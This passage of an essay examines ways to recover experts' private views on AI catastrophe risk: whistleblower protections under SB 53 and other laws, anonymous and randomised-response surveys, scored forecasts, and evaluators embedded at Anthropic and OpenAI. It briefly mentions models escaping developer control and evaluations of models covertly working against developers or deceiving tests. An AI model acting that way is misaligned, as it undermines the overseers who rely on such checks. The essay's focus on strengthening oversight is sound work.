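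OpenAI now has much of this in writing. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith, and the company has had an anonymous hotline since April 2024. When AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, assessed the policy, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs.

Such a promise lowers the suppression rate only if staff believe it. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports Balesni's claim that the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI said all three had broken rules on sensitive information and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Wang told her former colleagues that anyone who raised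 concerns "could be next", and if they believe her, some will keep quiet even if OpenAI is right.

### Whistleblower laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the milder bill that Newsom signed after vetoing SB 1047, gives some of these protections legal force. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents may report a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe, even if nobody has broken the law. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Any employee may report a breach of SB 53.

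LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps in the law. The law doesn't cover contractors or outside evaluators, though companies often rely on them for safety testing. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although a worker can also sue for damages. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection.

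A larger problem for later learners is that an employee could use every right in SB 53 without the public learning what they had said. The law protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues, but does not explicitly protect disclosures to the public or to outside groups such as METR, with which two of the fired OpenAI researchers had worked. It also exempts employees' reports from public-records requests.

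SB 53 may do more for the public record by forbidding AI developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models. As written, the ban covers statements that exaggerate the risk as well as false reassurance, and employees may report breaches. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it distinguishes insincerity from honest error, much as Kuran's theory does. But the ban applies to developers and probably doesn't cover a researcher's personal estimate of the risk.

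A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further, but it has not become law since Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so a company that ignored one could be breaking the law.

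| Rules | Who may report | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees, with wider rights for those who manage serious risks | Breaches of law, and dangers of catastrophe | Government, managers, certain colleagues |
| Federal bill | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, and substantial dangers to the public | Regulators, Congress, managers |
| European rules | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or authorities, and the public if the danger is imminent or the authorities fail to act |

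Outsiders can't yet see how often employees have used SB 53 to make disclosures. From 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly report that combines and anonymises information about them. The state will also publish anonymised yearly summaries of safety incidents, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Insiders have used older channels, as in July 2024, when OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements discouraged staff from talking to regulators.

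The people who come forward are likely to be the most alarmed, because a sceptic who thinks colleagues exaggerate has less reason to go through a formal procedure to say so. Five disclosures from a company of a thousand would show that at least five people are frightened, but the real number could be five hundred. Disclosures are therefore more useful for the facts in them, which other people can check, than as a count of worried employees.

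### Anonymous surveys

Readers could estimate how often experts suppress their views if they could compare what experts say under their own names with what the same experts say anonymously. Present surveys collect only the anonymous answers. AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys on AI risk, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but its response rate fell from 21 percent to 17 and then 15, so a change in the results could reflect a change in who answers.

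Braghieri's experiment on students offers a better design. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the experts that their names will be published, and promise the rest anonymity. Suppose 30 percent of the anonymous group put the risk of catastrophe above 10 percent, but only 12 percent of the named group do. About 60 percent of the experts with that view would then be hiding it when named. Repeating the survey each year would show whether the gap was closing.

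Anonymity may not reassure someone on a team of six who fears that an unusual answer will identify them. Survey researchers have a partial solution called randomised response. Each person privately tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60 out of 100 people say yes, about 50 did so because of the coin. That leaves roughly 10 yeses from the 50 who answered truthfully, so the estimate for the whole group is 20 percent. Nobody can tell whether any one person who said yes meant it, but the estimate is less precise because the coin decided about half the answers.

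The main objection to anonymous surveys is that respondents can be careless or strategic. Carelessness matters most for rare views. If 2 percent of researchers truly expect a catastrophe and 5 percent of respondents tick yes or no at random, the survey result will be 4.4 percent, more than double the true figure. Strategic answers are harder to detect. A researcher who knows that campaigners will quote the result to legislators can inflate or shrink an estimate without having to defend it. People who make named statements at least have to answer for them, which is a reason to publish such statements alongside the anonymous results.

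### Forecasts with dates

Some panels ask experts for predictions that anyone can check later. For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 339 experts to answer monthly surveys for three years. Such a panel can follow the same people over time, which the AI Impacts surveys can't, but only if those people keep responding. A panel that lost 2 percent of its remaining members every month would have fewer than half of its original members after three years, and those who stayed might be the ones most interested in AI risk.

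Scoring gives forecasters a reason to be sincere. Under a common rule, the Brier score, someone who gives an event a probability *q* receives a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if it happens and *q*² if it doesn't. If their private estimate is *p*, their expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

which is lowest when they say what they believe. A forecaster who privately thinks 20 percent but says 5 percent raises their expected penalty from 0.16 to 0.1825. That is a small price on a single question, and a person who fears ridicule might pay it. Over a hundred questions, a habit of shading would show in their record.

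But nobody can score a forecast of human extinction. In a tournament that the same institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other questions) gave 0.38 percent. Some of the shorter-term forecasts were due by 2025. The experts had given AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent, but AI reached it in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, and people who were more worried about catastrophe were not clearly better or worse at the short-term questions. A good record is therefore a reason to trust someone's forecasts about next year's models, but so far it hasn't helped readers decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

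### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can give readers evidence about AI systems that doesn't depend on what a company's staff are willing to say. Until recently, they worked largely on the companies' terms. OpenAI, for example, told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported outside assessors' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant". Evaluators tended to see a model only just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests this late could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

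In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

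A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The organisations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before the public reads about them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Such delays are normal for security flaws, but they also let a company release a model before the public learns of its problems.

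| Assessor | Where | What it examines | What the company can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks across the company, with employee-like access | Narrow categories of sensitive information |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Confidential information |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Confidential information, and what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
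| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

METR's work at Anthropic shows how inside access can add to the public record. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, but that the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. This is one of the few documented cases in AI where an outsider has compared a private statement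 with its public counterpart, and as with the virologists, the two differed in how much confidence they expressed.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can use this second opinion without knowing what anyone at Anthropic privately feared.

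Redactions limit how far readers can check an outside evaluation. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could disclose that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, and could list what they were and weren't able to discuss. Readers know that something is missing, which a secret non-disparagement clause would have hidden. But they have to take METR's word for what the evidence shows, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that repeatable tests matter as well as access. Other people can rerun such tests instead of taking the evaluator's word for the results.

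OpenAI's arrangement is narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six-week pilot is not comparable to such access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that such programmes have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them.

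These limits hardly affect tests of a model, but they make it much harder to learn what staff believe. Slack messages revealed the virologists' doubts, and a worried engineer is unlikely to confide in an assessor who has to inform management first. Apollo can at least publish that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

The main objection is that companies choose their own evaluators and can end the arrangement, which gives evaluators a reason to avoid offending them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the evaluators OpenAI chose but repeats a report that the company had considered buying one of them, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Many evaluators also belong to the same social circles as the labs' safety staff, where alarm can be the expected opinion. A legal duty to submit to audits would reduce the pressure to avoid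 offending companies. Newsom had signed legislation on independent audits by mid-September 2026, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*.

### Separating beliefs from proposals

Experts can also make their statements easier to interpret, with almost no effort, by stating separately what they believe and what they are asking for. An adviser might tell a committee, "I think the chance of a catastrophe is about 20 percent. I would prefer an international halt. Today I am asking you for audits, because I think you can pass them." A sceptic could say that the chance is below 1 percent and support the same audits to protect against fraud. The committee would then know that two people who want the same law disagree about the danger. It would also help if each said whether the number came from their own analysis or from someone they trust.

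This would meet most of Leahy and Alfour's complaint without requiring anyone to campaign for a halt. However, the adviser's opponents may quote the first sentence to defeat the request in the third, which is what people who warn of "poisoning the well" fear. Experts could also still hide their beliefs, but they would have to state something they don't believe rather than mislead by omission. Many people who are comfortable leaving something out would hesitate to lie.

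### Inviting dissent

Sunstein, whose review of Kuran's book questioned whether private views are any more genuine than public ones, has argued for changing the groups in which people form their views. In *Why Societies Need Dissent* (2003), he argues that a dissenter gives the group information and loses reputation for it, while a conformist benefits from what others reveal and adds nothing. People tend to see these roles the other way around, with the dissenter as selfish and the conformist as loyal.

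In a later experiment, Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie brought about 60 people in Colorado together in small, like-minded groups, some from liberal Boulder and some from conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change and two other political issues. After the discussions, the liberal groups were more liberal, the conservative groups were more conservative, and members of each group disagreed less with one another, even in their anonymous answers. An anonymous survey of a close-knit laboratory or safety institute could therefore miss doubts that people had before they talked to their colleagues.

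Collecting opinions early could make the record more reliable. Before a meeting about releasing a model, an AI developer could ask everyone for an anonymous written estimate of the risk, then have the most senior person speak last at the meeting. A safety institute could do the same before deciding that a new result is alarming. Either could also appoint someone to argue the unpopular side.

In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, people who faced a sincere dissenter thought more widely about a problem than people who faced someone assigned to play devil's advocate, perhaps because they knew the devil's advocate didn't mean it. Sincere dissenters can be wrong too, as Sunstein accepts, and if an organisation rewards disagreement, some people may disagree just for show. An AI company would gain more from not punishing the doubters it already has than from appointing a devil's advocate.

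### Beliefs that outlast a correction

Even a perfect record would not undo what people learned from the old one. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still blamed the paint and gas when asked about the fire's thick smoke and explosions. They did this less often when the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson.

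Someone who concluded years ago that AI was harmless because the experts seemed calm may be in a similar position. The experts may have been insincere, but the person no longer needs to remember their calm to hold the conclusion. The same is true of someone who became afraid because other people exaggerated. The warehouse experiment suggests that new survey figures would help more if they were published with an explanation of why the experts had spoken as they did, such as a contract they had signed or a funder they did not want to lose.
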